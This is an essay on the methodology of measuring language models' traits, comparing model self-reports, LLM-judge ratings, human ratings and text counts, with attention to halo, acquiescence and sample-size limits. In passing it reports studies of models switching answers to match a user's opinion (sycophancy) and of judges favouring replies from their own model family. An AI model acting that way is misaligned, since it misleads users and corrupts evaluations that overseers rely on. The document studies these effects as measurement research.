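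Rating each criterion in a separate call does not solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language model judges and Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for the permitted answers. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For assistant replies, agreement was .66 among the judges and .31 with the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pattern held whether the language models rated one criterion at a time or all of them together. Noise in the human labels could produce some of this gap.

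Choosing judges with different errors helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at only .07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different providers. The correlation was also based on errors in judging which reply is better, so both kinds of judge could still favour the same assistant style when they rate a trait.

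Contreras used human ratings as the main criterion because language model judges may share biases with the models they rate. For one trait, responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's.

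## What agreement between self-report, judges and behaviour shows

Contreras could see the difference between .53 and .18 only because the same 25 models had scores from self-reports, judge ratings, human ratings and simple counts of the text.

### Five factors in the self-reports

Contreras wrote the questionnaire for language models, so its items describe things they do, such as hedging, refusing, apologising and adding detail nobody asked for. It has 240 statements to agree or disagree with and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each. Contreras kept 100 of the statements after a factor analysis, and these form five factors.

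| Factor | Statements | Share of variance | An answer that counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 8.0% | Disagreeing with "I treat each interaction as a single question-and-answer exchange" |
| Deference | 26 | 7.8% | Disagreeing with "I treat questions about my preferences as legitimate and worth engaging with" |
| Guardedness | 16 | 5.5% | Agreeing with "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" |
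| Boldness | 10 | 5.0% | Agreeing with "I take creative risks in my responses even when a conventional answer is available" |
| Verbosity | 19 | 4.9% | Agreeing with "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" |

Responsiveness comes closest to a general "good assistant" factor. Its statements come from 11 of the 12 tendencies that Contreras set out to cover, and he links it to the helpful persona that models learn in post-training. But it explains barely more variance than Deference, and the factors correlate only weakly with each other. The highest correlation is .38, between Deference and Verbosity, and Guardedness correlates at no more than .09 with any other factor.

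These results are evidence against the claim that a single factor underlies everything a model reports about itself, though it is less certain that there are exactly five factors. A standard test for the number of factors suggested 19, and Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine. The five reappeared almost unchanged in a second set of runs, but those runs came from the same 25 models. Leaving out OpenAI's four models changed the Verbosity factor considerably.

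The scores that Contreras compared with behaviour are less independent of each other than the factors are. Each score is the average of a factor's statements, and small overlaps between factors can add up over many statements. Across models, the Responsiveness score correlates at −.63 with Boldness and .43 with Deference, and Deference correlates at −.64 with Guardedness. The other seven correlations are between −.28 and .28.

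Even so, one factor alone can't produce these scores. If it did, each correlation would be the product of two loadings, and it would follow that

r(Responsiveness, Boldness) × r(Deference, Guardedness) = r(Responsiveness, Guardedness) × r(Deference, Boldness),

because both sides multiply the same four loadings. The left side is (−.63) × (−.64) = .40, while the right side can't exceed .28 × .28 = .08. Both figures are uncertain with 25 models, but the difference is large.

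### A lean in the answers

About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed to control for acquiescence, but item selection undid the balance. In the final questionnaire, agreeing with any Guardedness, Boldness or Verbosity statement raises the score on that scale, while agreeing with any Responsiveness or Deference statement lowers it. The three large correlations are negative between Responsiveness and Boldness, negative between Deference and Guardedness, and positive between Responsiveness and Deference, which are the signs that a general tendency to agree would produce.

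Some of the statements also contradict each other. A model raises its Responsiveness score by disagreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also by disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated. Gemma 3 27B has the lowest Responsiveness score, 1.49, which means that its average answer to these statements was 4.51 out of 5 and that it agreed with nearly all of them.

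Contreras accepts that acquiescence may make the scales look more consistent than they are, and advises treating Boldness and Verbosity as scales with only forward-keyed items. The scoring key suggests that all five scales have this problem. A uniform tendency to agree or disagree is a single factor, so it can't be the whole explanation, but models may have different tendencies on different kinds of statement. If so, a high Responsiveness score may partly reflect a reluctance to agree, which would make it a doubtful measure of the assistant role.

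The same models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire fit this reading. Contreras scored extraversion only from its forward-keyed items because the full scale was unreliable. This score correlates at .53 with Boldness and −.47 with Responsiveness, and a tendency to agree would again produce these signs. Neither correlation is significant after correction for the 25 comparisons in the table.

### People and judges agree with each other

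Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the 2,500 replies, each skipping those from its own developer's models. People rated 300 of the replies, with an average of about three ratings per reply. Averaged over the five factors, human and judge ratings of the models correlated at .51. Self-reports correlated at only .13 with the judges' ratings and .09 with people's.

Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly other measures can correlate with them. Contreras estimated the ratings' reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the results. The last column below shows the correlations corrected for unreliability.

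| | Self-report with people | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | about −.14 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .31 | .71 |

For four of the factors, noise doesn't explain the lack of agreement. Guardedness is the clearest case. People rate it more reliably than any other factor, and their ratings correlate at .63 with the judges', yet the models that call themselves guarded are not the ones people find guarded. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, describes itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rate it well above average.

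Verbosity is the exception, although its corrected value is based on very noisy ratings. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

Text counts, which need no rater, give similar results. Models' self-rated verbosity barely correlates with the length of their replies (r = .12), though it correlates somewhat more with how often they offer further help (.35). Self-rated responsiveness is almost unrelated to the use of headings, lists and bold text (.09). Judges' ratings of verbosity correlate with word count at .87, but people's ratings do so at only .44. Raters had to assess whether a reply gave more information than the user asked for, and the judges seem to have rated mainly its length.

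Counts can fail too. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" as signs of refusal, but people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded (−.42). The count probably picked up polite deflections, so it can't test the self-reports.

Some of the gap between self-report and behaviour may come from a poor match between the questionnaire and the ratings. For Responsiveness, raters assessed a single statement, that the AI responded to the user's specific situation instead of giving a generic answer. The 29 questionnaire statements cover much more, including tone, length and confidence. The two forms of self-report also disagree with each other, as statement and scenario scores for the same tendency correlated at −.07 on average. This is weak evidence because there were only five scenarios per tendency, but a self-report that changes with the format of the question is unlikely to predict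 behaviour.

### The single-factor bound

On Responsiveness, self-reports correlate at .53 with judges and .18 with people, while people and judges correlate at .59. Contreras tested whether one disposition could produce all three correlations. Call its loadings *s* on self-report, *j* on judge ratings and *h* on human ratings, and suppose that none is negative and that nothing else links the channels. Then

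r(self, people) = s × h

r(self, judges) = s × j

r(people, judges) = h × j.

Multiplying the last two gives s × h × j². Since j² is the share of the variance in judge ratings that the disposition explains, it can't exceed 1, and so

r(self, people) ≥ r(self, judges) × r(people, judges).

The right side is .53 × .59 = .31 (.32 from unrounded values), but the observed correlation is .18. To produce these figures, the disposition would have to explain about 170% of the variance in the judges' ratings, which is impossible.

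The bound still holds when the human ratings contain random error. The error lowers *h*, which appears on both sides, so both sides shrink in the same proportion.

The main difficulty is the small number of models. By the usual formula, a correlation of .18 across 25 models has a 95% interval from about −.23 to .54, and the other two correlations are nearly as uncertain. When Contreras resampled the models, the shortfall of .14 had a 95% interval from −.07 to .36. Zero and negative values mean no shortfall, so the data don't rule out a single factor. If the estimate stayed the same and the error shrank with the square root of the number of models, the interval would exclude zero with about 60 models. A new study would need about 120 models for a good chance of detecting a shortfall this size, and probably more, since models from one developer resemble each other.

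In a simpler comparison, self-reports agree more closely with the judges than with people (p = .042), but this difference would not remain significant after correcting for testing five factors.

The first version of the study reported a correlation of only .04 between self-reports and people's ratings on Responsiveness, and concluded that no single disposition could fit the data. Contreras later found that the scores had combined items keyed in opposite directions. Correcting the scores raised the correlation to .18. The result was then only suggestive evidence against a single disposition, not a formal rejection of it.

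Even if the shortfall were confirmed, we wouldn't know which two channels share a second source. Contreras suspects that self-reports and judges do. But people and judges read the same replies, so some of their .59 agreement could come from features of those replies that the questionnaire doesn't cover, which would also raise the bound.

Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and judges from .53 to .67, so if the two do share something, it isn't an obvious feature of the text. Contreras suggests that both reflect a common standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Another possibility is that more capable models both agree less readily with questionnaire statements and write replies that judges prefer. The study tested neither explanation.

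### What a check with judges alone would have found

On Responsiveness, models' self-reports correlate with human ratings at .18, which is not distinguishable from zero. Self-reports correlate with the judges' ratings at .53, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, and the judges' ratings correlate with human ratings at .59. A researcher who used human ratings only to check the judges would see just the last two correlations. They would naturally conclude that models which call themselves responsive also seem responsive to people, which the direct comparison does not support.

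The reasoning fails because two good correlations don't guarantee a third. If *a* is the correlation between self-report and judges and *b* the correlation between judges and people, the correlation between self-report and people can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two of the correlations are .53 and .59, the third can be anywhere from −.37 to almost 1. The third must be positive only if the squares of the other two sum to more than 1, and here they sum to .63. Two correlations of .8 would guarantee a positive third, but it could still be as low as .28.

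Using more judges wouldn't have exposed the problem, since Contreras already used three from different developers.

### Traits that come from a prompt

Studies of prompted personas report much better results. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each model answered in 1,250 conditions, which combined 50 short life descriptions with five introductions to the items and five wordings of the response scale.

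| | Same trait, two questionnaires | Average margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2 7B (base model) | −.01 | −.03 |

The researchers required a margin of at least .40, and the larger instruction-tuned models mostly reached it or came close. In four of them, including Flan-PaLM 540B, every same-trait correlation was also higher than the correlations between that trait and the others. The traits were much better separated than the default-state data in earlier sections would suggest.

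However, both channels are questionnaires, so they share most questionnaire biases. The design may add another, because each condition used the same introduction and scale wording for both questionnaires. If a model gives higher answers on a scale from A to E than on one from 1 to 5, its scores on both questionnaires can shift together. For Flan-PaLM 540B, different traits correlated at about .39 across the two questionnaires (.90 minus .51), and such shifts could explain some of that correlation.

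Serapio-García and colleagues were concerned about this and ran a second test on text the models wrote. They prompted four models to show one trait at a chosen level from 1 to 9, using phrases such as "extremely talkative", and had the models write social media posts. A separate program that estimates personality from text rated the posts. Its ratings correlated at .67 on average with the models' questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in earlier research on people.

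The shared prompt can explain most or all of the .67 correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings of the posts. The prompted trait levels correlated at .77 on average with the post ratings, and at .80 or more with the questionnaire scores in nearly all the models tested. If the prompt were the only link between the posts and the questionnaires, the two should still correlate at about .77 × .80 = .62. The comparison is rough, because the .67 also covers prompts aimed at other traits. The test shows that models can follow a trait instruction in both questionnaire answers and posts, which is useful for building a character, but it doesn't show that a model's default answers predict its default writing.

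Zhang and colleagues compared three channels that differ more than two questionnaires do. In 68% of tests on personas of 40 fictional characters and 35 real people, scores for the same trait agreed more across the channels than scores for different traits did. This suggests that models can largely keep six traits apart. The researchers also compared the personas' self-reports with personality votes by users of a website, and found an average correlation of .62. This confirms that the models can portray a known character, but they may have learned what people think of these characters from their training text.

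### Why persona data look better

In that study, agreement between self-report and behaviour was .74 when the prompt contained only raw dialogue and .92 when it named the character and stated the traits. More explicit prompts make the personas differ more clearly in their traits, which raises every same-trait correlation.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that in each channel the method factor has a variance of 5 and random error a variance of 3, and that the two channels' method factors correlate at .5. The traits are unrelated, and the two data sets differ only in how much the cases vary in them.

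| | Trait variance | Same trait, different channels | Different traits, different channels | Different traits, same channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default models | 2 | .45 | .25 | .50 |
| Prompted personas | 10 | .69 | .14 | .28 |

The default models fail the Campbell-Fiske comparison between .45 and .50, while the personas pass easily with the same instruments and the same amount of bias. Real persona data may do better still, since any habit the model keeps in every persona doesn't affect correlations across personas.

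The persona studies and the study by Contreras are compatible. The instruments can detect a large difference in assertiveness when a prompt creates one, but the differences between 25 assistants may be too small to measure, because developers train their models towards similar characters.

Persona data can still overstate agreement because it relies on language models throughout. If a model associates assertiveness with productivity, it will portray assertive personas as productive in every channel, and the two traits will correlate whether or not they do in people. A persona described as cheerful may also agree more with questionnaire statements and write in a tone that a judge rates highly.

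Agreement also depends on how researchers compute it. The figures of .74 and .92 compare a persona's whole profile of six traits across channels. Such correlations can be high just because some traits score higher than others for almost everyone. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. It scored the people who wrote 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales. The researchers extracted features from each post in two ways, with word lists and with a language model, and GPT-4o turned each set of features into scores.

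For a typical post, the two methods' profiles correlated at .71. But the correlation across posts for a single scale averaged only .06, so an author's neuroticism score by one method barely predicted their score by the other.

Harry and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, meaning that the methods use the scales differently. But if one method only gives higher or more spread-out scores, this can't explain the difference, because neither changes a correlation. More likely, GPT-4o produced a similar average profile for everyone, whatever the features.

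This weakness affects Zhang and colleagues' results less. Trait by trait across the 75 personas, self-reports correlated at .80 with the scenario choices and .71 with the judged text. A persona's behaviour also matched its own self-report better than other personas' self-reports.

### Self-report and behaviour in tasks

Writing in character resembles answering a questionnaire more than playing a card game does. *The Personality Illusion* compared the self-reports of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion, and is scored on whether it changes its answer. The other tasks measured stereotyping, how well the model's confidence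 matched its accuracy, and how consistent its confidence was when it reconsidered.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share of associations in the predicted direction was somewhat higher for the largest models, at 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

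These percentages are weaker evidence against self-reports than they look. The researchers related traits to behaviour across 27 runs of each model, combining three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions, and adjusted for prompt and temperature. The remaining variation is mostly random differences between runs of the same model. If a model's traits are stable, they hardly vary across these runs, which leaves almost no variation to correlate with behaviour. A model could report its caution accurately in every run and still show no association between its reports and its behaviour.

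Persona prompts give a fairer test because they do change the self-reports. Prompting models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but barely changed how often they gave sycophantic answers. Prompting for self-control raised self-reported self-control but had no clear effect on risk-taking. In Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment, however, trait prompts changed the models' posts about as much as their questionnaire answers. A prompt can therefore change how a model describes itself and how it writes without changing its choices, so agreement between a questionnaire and written text is poor evidence about what the model will do.

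The link between a trait and a task can also be weak because broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, even in people. An agreeable person, for example, doesn't always give in to others. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also asked models about their intention to perform the behaviour being tested. They varied whether the questions and the task were in the same conversation. This matters for interpreting any agreement, because a model that can see its earlier answers may act in line with them only because they are in its context.

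### What each pair of channels can confirm

Whether agreement between two channels is evidence of a trait depends on what else the channels share. The table covers models in their default state. In persona data, every pair of channels also shares the persona prompt.

| Pair | What they may share besides the trait | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two questionnaires | Directional response bias, socially desirable responding, answer format | The model describes itself consistently |
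| Self-report and judge | A learned standard of what a good assistant sounds like | Language models would recognise the self-description in the replies |
| Judge and people | The replies themselves, and a liking for the same style | The judge can stand in for people on that criterion |
| Self-report and people | Little, if the raters never see the self-report | The self-description matches what readers notice |
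| Self-report and a task or text count | Little, if the model answers in separate conversations | The model does what it reports, in that kind of situation |
| Judge and text count | The replies themselves | The judge responds to the feature counted |

Agreement between judges and people is the easiest kind to read too much into, because both may be responding to style. Text counts can help, as word counts did for Verbosity, but only for traits that show up in countable features of the text.

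None of these pairs shows which channel is at fault when the two disagree. The low correlation between self-reported and rated Guardedness might mean that models describe themselves badly, or that 20 everyday requests gave them too few occasions to be guarded. The data from Contreras hint at the second explanation. On the four requests written to test caution, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings was .35 instead of slightly negative. With so few requests, the difference could easily be chance, and testing it would require a larger set of borderline requests.

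## Telling a method factor from a real general disposition

Suppose a developer successfully trains models to be kinder, calmer and more careful. Scores on all three traits rise, and they correlate across models to the extent that the models differ in how much of this training they had. If another developer only trains models to sound warm and tidy, a judge biased toward that style may also give them higher scores on the same three traits. Factor analysis finds a general factor in both cases. If researchers remove the factor in the first case, they will wrongly conclude that the training did nothing. If they keep it in the second, they will mistake a change in style for improvements in all three traits.

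Adding a real general disposition to the earlier two-channel model shows why the correlations look alike:

score = a × trait + h × disposition + g × method factor + error.

If the specific traits are unrelated, different traits measured through different channels now correlate at r_cross = h² + g²c. This sum combines the disposition and the shared bias, so a single value of r_cross cannot separate them. Researchers need channels or items where they can expect one of the two to be absent.

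### The same dispute about people

People whose self-reports are favourable on one Big Five trait tend to score favourably on the others too, and in 2007 Musek extracted a single general factor of personality from such self-reports in three samples. People who scored high on it also reported more life satisfaction and self-esteem. Psychologists have argued for years about whether the factor reflects real social effectiveness or how favourably people describe themselves.

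*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five explanations for correlations between trait judgments. Two concern the person described: the traits share a cause, or one trait affects the other. The other three are overlap in the meaning of the words, how much the rater likes the person, and the rater's response style.

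Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, tried to separate liking from real relations between traits. Their halo-alpha-beta model has two broad trait factors and one halo factor. Alpha links agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, beta links extraversion and openness, and halo affects all five ratings. In simplified form,

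agreeableness rating = p × alpha + q × halo + rest

extraversion rating = p × beta + q × halo + rest.

If alpha and beta are unrelated, with p = .5 and q = .4, then agreeableness correlates with conscientiousness at .25 + .16 = .41 and with extraversion at .16. The second correlation comes entirely from halo.

Ratings by different people show whether each factor is specific to one rater. In four multitrait-multimethod analyses, alpha and beta agreed moderately across raters, but halo was mainly unique to each rater. Halo also correlated highly with a validated measure of bias in self-ratings, and more strongly with self-esteem than with the Big Five self-ratings. Anusic and colleagues concluded that halo reflects how people really see themselves, which is too positively, and not just how they fill in forms. Halo was stable when people repeated the questionnaire after a short interval, so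 stability alone doesn't show that a factor is a real disposition.

Results from larger datasets are mostly consistent with this. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 45 samples by Chang and colleagues, different traits correlated at .16 when one acquaintance rated both. The correlation was .03 when one trait was self-rated and the other was rated by an acquaintance, and .04 when two acquaintances rated one trait each. *The Elusive General Factor of Personality*, a meta-analysis covering 11,941 people, also found only weak support for the idea that a general factor is a real trait.

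Studies that changed the items also suggest that the general factor partly reflects how flattering the items are. Bäckström and Björklund reworded a questionnaire in more neutral language, and the general factor's share of the variance in the total score fell from .53 to .27. Pettersson and colleagues used sets of four words such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". Their general factor grouped equally flattering words even when their meanings were opposite, such as "assertive" and "modest".

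About half of the general factor survived the neutral wording, so there is still a case for a real factor. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) argue that differences between groups of raters, such as managers and coworkers, can reflect valid perspectives on a person's work rather than halo. In several studies that Leising and colleagues review, correcting for scores on social desirability scales lowered the agreement between raters. McCrae and Costa's explanation was that some people do make a better impression on everyone, so the correction removed something the raters had correctly noticed.

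### Why agreement across raters proves less for language models

Halo was unique to each human rater because raters differ in whom they like. Leising and colleagues divide a rater's liking into three parts: how positively the rater sees people in general, how much the rater likes this person, and how much the average rater likes this person. Correlating scores from different raters removes the first two parts but not the third, which all the raters share.

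This third part may be large in language model judges, since similar post-training could give them and the rated model the same standard for a good reply. Self-report and judge ratings would then share the same halo, and would agree just as they would if the disposition were real. So a general factor that remains when the rater changes is only weak evidence of a disposition, though one that disappears is still good evidence of bias.

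Judges can also favour replies from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the coefficient for this preference was .370 on 248 comparisons where blind human raters had reached a consensus, and .382 after controlling for the human verdict. Differences in quality that people could see therefore did not explain the preference, though the human raters agreed with one another only moderately.

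Choosing judges from unrelated families should remove this bias, but it may not make the judges independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of .94 to .97 in panels of Qwen3 judges and .66 to .71 in panels of MiniMax judges, and found that mixing families did not make errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. A fair test should therefore vary the judge's prompt as well as the judge.

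### A general factor in the words themselves

Human raters use the same trait words as language models but have had different training. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to look for a general factor in three classic sets of trait words, based on how people use such words in books and online. It found a general factor running from undesirable to desirable traits. This factor correlated at .86 with the general factor in human ratings from a 1997 study by Saucier and Goldberg, and changed little with different prompts or statistical methods.

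So the factor can appear without anyone observing a person or a model. A judge that notices a reply is polite could also rate it honest and patient because those words usually go with "polite". If models differ in politeness, their scores for honesty and patience will then correlate too. A respondent that has accepted one flattering description of itself could accept the next one too, for the same reason.

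Human raters are an imperfect check because they could also make this inference. D'Andrade showed in 1965 that ratings of how similar trait words are in meaning could almost perfectly predict the results of factor analyses of personality ratings. But language may link "kind" with "honest" because kind people tend to be honest. Similarity in meaning is therefore a possible common source of trait scores, but D'Andrade's finding doesn't show how much of any model's score comes from it. Text counts and behaviour in tasks are useful because nobody has to choose a trait word to obtain them.

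### What each reading predicts

| Test | If the general factor is bias | If it is a real disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Compare self-reports with blind human ratings and text counts | Different traits hardly correlate across these channels | Different traits still correlate |
| Reword the items neutrally, or match them for desirability | The factor shrinks | The factor stays about the same size |
| Add nonsense or irrelevant traits | Their scores follow the general score | Their scores are unrelated to it |
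| Have judges from unrelated families rate different traits | The traits correlate less | The correlation barely changes |
| Predict behaviour in tasks | The general score predicts little | The general score predicts behaviour relevant to several traits |

For the second test, neutral single statements work better than the matched pairs used by Okada and colleagues, because pairs hide the common level being tested. Sets of four words can also help, such as "candid", "tactless", "tactful" and "evasive" for honesty. A model that endorses "candid" and "tactless" is consistent about content, while one that endorses "candid" and "tactful" is consistent about desirability. The second pattern does not prove bias, however, because good post-training could make a model both candid and tactful.

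The third test uses a negative control, a measure that the suspected bias can affect but the disposition can't. For directional response bias, the control can be a set of statements containing an invented word, as in the Gavagai scale. For halo, it should be a desirable quality on which the rated models can't differ. A researcher could insert the same paragraph into every model's reply and have the judge rate that paragraph's accuracy. Because the paragraph is identical each time, any systematic difference between models in these ratings must come from the rest of the reply. Asking whether the writer seems punctual would be a poorer control, because a careful model might well write like a punctual person.

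The behavioural test should include both the general score and the specific trait:

behaviour = b₀ + b₁ × general score + b₂ × trait score + error.

For caution, the behaviour might be whether a model checks before deleting files. If b₁ is clearly positive for this task and for others on honesty and kindness, the general score reflects something about how models behave. If b₂ is also positive, the caution score adds information the general score lacks. The general score should come from the other traits and from a channel that shares no text with the tasks.

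### Bifactor models

In a bifactor model, every score depends on the general factor and on one specific factor:

score = λ × general + s × specific + error.

All the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose a battery has two scores for each of three traits, with λ = .6 and s = .5 throughout. Two scores for the same trait correlate at .36 + .25 = .61, and scores for different traits correlate at .36. The general factor's share of the variance in the total score, known as omega hierarchical, is

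ω_H = (sum of the λs)² / variance of the total.

Here the sum is 3.6 and the variance of the total is 18.3, so ω_H is 3.6²/18.3 = .71. Bäckström and Björklund used the same statistic.

The general factor in this statistical model includes everything that all the traits share, whatever the cause. If training has made language models both kinder and more careful, the specific factors will include only the kindness and caution not explained by that shared improvement. With only two scores per trait, the researcher must also assume that both scores depend equally on that trait's specific factor.

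The signs of the loadings can separate acquiescence from a bias towards desirable answers (see the earlier table of sources), but a real tendency to be good would produce the same signs as that bias. *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder* reanalyses data from a personality disorder questionnaire in which 23 of 25 scales loaded above .5 on a general factor. Clinical researchers had treated a factor like this as a real disposition, but the paper argues that it may largely be a response style, because similar factors in self-ratings don't agree with ratings by others.

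### Using one channel as the reference

The correlated traits, correlated methods minus one model, or CTC(M−1), makes one channel the standard for the others. With human ratings as the reference,

human rating = trait + error

judge rating = b × trait + method + error.

"Trait" here means the part of the human ratings that is free of random error. "Method" means the systematic part of the judge's scores that the human ratings can't predict. The model therefore has one fewer method factor than it has methods. Eid shows in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* that these definitions make the trait and method factors uncorrelated, so researchers don't have to assume it separately.

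The result depends heavily on whose ratings are used as the reference for the trait. In Contreras's data on Responsiveness, self-reports correlate at .18 with human ratings, which have a reliability of .47. With people as the reference, the trait explains about .18²/.47 = 7% of the variance in self-reports. With the judges as the reference, it explains at least .53² = 28%. Changing the definition of the trait in this way makes the same self-reports look four times as valid.

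When human ratings are the reference, the CTC(M−1) model treats any effect of a warm tone on those ratings as part of the trait. If a judge correctly spots a subtle error that people miss, the model treats this as a method effect, and removing it makes the judge's scores worse. With several judges, the extension in *A CTC(M−1) Model for Different Types of Raters* can separate the bias they share from the bias specific to each, but still only relative to the reference.

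*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) addresses this weakness in studies of answer quality. It warns that if the people who build a reference set share the judges' biases, the usual calculations give wrong results with no sign of error. It proposes a way to estimate this overlap in bias, but every real panel of judges it tested failed the preliminary check of the method's assumptions.

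Another approach estimates the bias from the judges' own scores. *CARE* (2026) models a reply's true quality together with hidden influences on all the judges, such as the reply's length or formality. According to *From Many Voices to One*, which uses the same method, this reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%. The method is promising for judging answers, but a researcher measuring traits would still have to decide whether a hidden influence such as formality is bias or part of conscientiousness.

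### Partialling out a general score

Researchers can also calculate a general score z and remove it from the correlation between two scores x and y:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If self-reported and judged honesty correlate at .50, and each correlates at .60 with the general score, their partial correlation controlling for that score is (.50 − .36)/.64 = .22. The formula assumes that the relations are linear and that the general score contains only what the researcher wants to remove.

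That second assumption fails if z is the average of all the traits, including the two under study. For example, five unrelated traits with equal variance each correlate at .45 with their average. Partialling out that average changes the correlation between every pair from 0 to −.25. Leaving the two traits out of the average solves this.

Controlling for a noisy general score removes too little of the general factor's influence. Suppose x and y share only a general factor, on which both load at .7. They correlate at .49, and controlling for a perfect measure of the factor would reduce this to zero. If the general score has a reliability of only .6, the partial correlation is still .28, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of a specific trait.

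Even if a general score is measured perfectly, removing it from the data doesn't show whether what was removed was bias. In the data from Plisiecki and colleagues, the score from a questionnaire designed to detect socially desirable responding correlates at .91 with the dominant component, so partialling it out would remove 83% of the component's variance. That would be a good correction if the questionnaire detected only false self-praise, but a model that really behaves well would also give many of the favourable answers.

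### How many models a test needs

A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 1), which is .20 for 25 models. In the earlier two-channel example, the trait part was .16, which the researcher must find by subtracting r_cross (.392) from r_same (.552). Across 25 models, this difference has a standard error of about .17, slightly larger than the difference itself. Detecting it reliably from one such pair of correlations would take roughly 225 models.

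These figures treat every model as an independent case, but models from one family share training data and methods. If each family contributes m models, and the similarity between siblings is ρ_x on one score and ρ_y on the other, the effective number for testing whether two scores are unrelated is about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_x × ρ_y).

If models in the same family have a similarity of .7 on both scores, twenty-four models from six families count as about ten independent models. The standard error then rises from .21 to about .34.

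Contreras left out one developer at a time and found that no correlation of .20 or more changed sign. This check shows that no single family determined the sign of those correlations, but it doesn't make up for the small number of families. Researchers should also resample whole families when they calculate intervals, because adding more sizes of the same model increases N much more than it increases the evidence.

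### A worked audit

In this example, a battery measures honesty, caution and kindness in 40 independent models through self-report, judge ratings and blind human ratings. The questionnaires are balanced, and the judge scores each trait in a separate call. The invented results below are averages over the three traits.

| Channels | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Within any one channel | – | .40 |
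| Self-report and judge | .48 | .28 |
| Judge and people | .39 | .19 |
| Self-report and people | .30 | .10 |

The gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations is .20 in every pair of channels. For self-report and people, averaging over the traits gives this gap a standard error of about .07, much smaller than a single pair of correlations would give. The battery therefore seems to measure something specific to each trait.

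Different traits correlate at .28 between self-reports and the judge's ratings but at only .10 between self-reports and people's ratings. The extra .18 comes from something self-reports and the judge share but people do not, probably a standard for what a good assistant sounds like. Comparing self-reports only with the judge's ratings would have made a general disposition look almost three times as strong.

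The negative control gives a second estimate. The judge's accuracy ratings of the identical inserted paragraph correlate at .30 with its trait ratings. If the judge's overall impression affects both equally, that impression accounts for .30 of the .40 correlation between different traits in the judge's ratings. The remaining .10 equals the correlation between different traits when one is self-reported and the other is rated by people.

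This remaining .10 could be a general disposition, a real relation between the three traits, or an effect of language on both people and models. Its standard error is about .10 even after averaging, so it could also be chance. Confirming it would take about 300 independent models. The researcher can therefore report the specific traits with some confidence, report the general score alongside them, and leave open whether a general disposition exists.

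An experiment would be more practical than finding 300 models. A researcher could train several copies of one model on kindness alone, then test whether they also become more honest and cautious in tasks. This would show whether the traits change together under that training, but it would not explain why existing models differ.

### When every score rises after training

Suppose the researcher now trains one model further, and the same judge gives it higher scores on all three traits. This before-and-after comparison has only two cases, so it can't establish a factor. The researcher needs to find out how much of the rise comes from a change in the traits.

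The comparison should include a run on neutral data, to allow for drift, and the inserted paragraph as a negative control. The judge should rate old and new replies in mixed order without knowing which is which. The changes below are invented and are given in standard deviations of the original trait ratings. The last column is each change minus the 0.40 rise in the control.

| | Trained model | Neutral run | Difference | After subtracting the control |
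|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.60 | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Caution | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Kindness | +0.70 | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Inserted paragraph | +0.45 | +0.05 | +0.40 | – |

Most of the rise seems to come from the judge's general preference for the new replies. The subtraction is accurate only if this preference affects the traits as much as the control. If it affects them less, the last column understates the improvement. The researcher should look for the same changes in human ratings and in tasks, and repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

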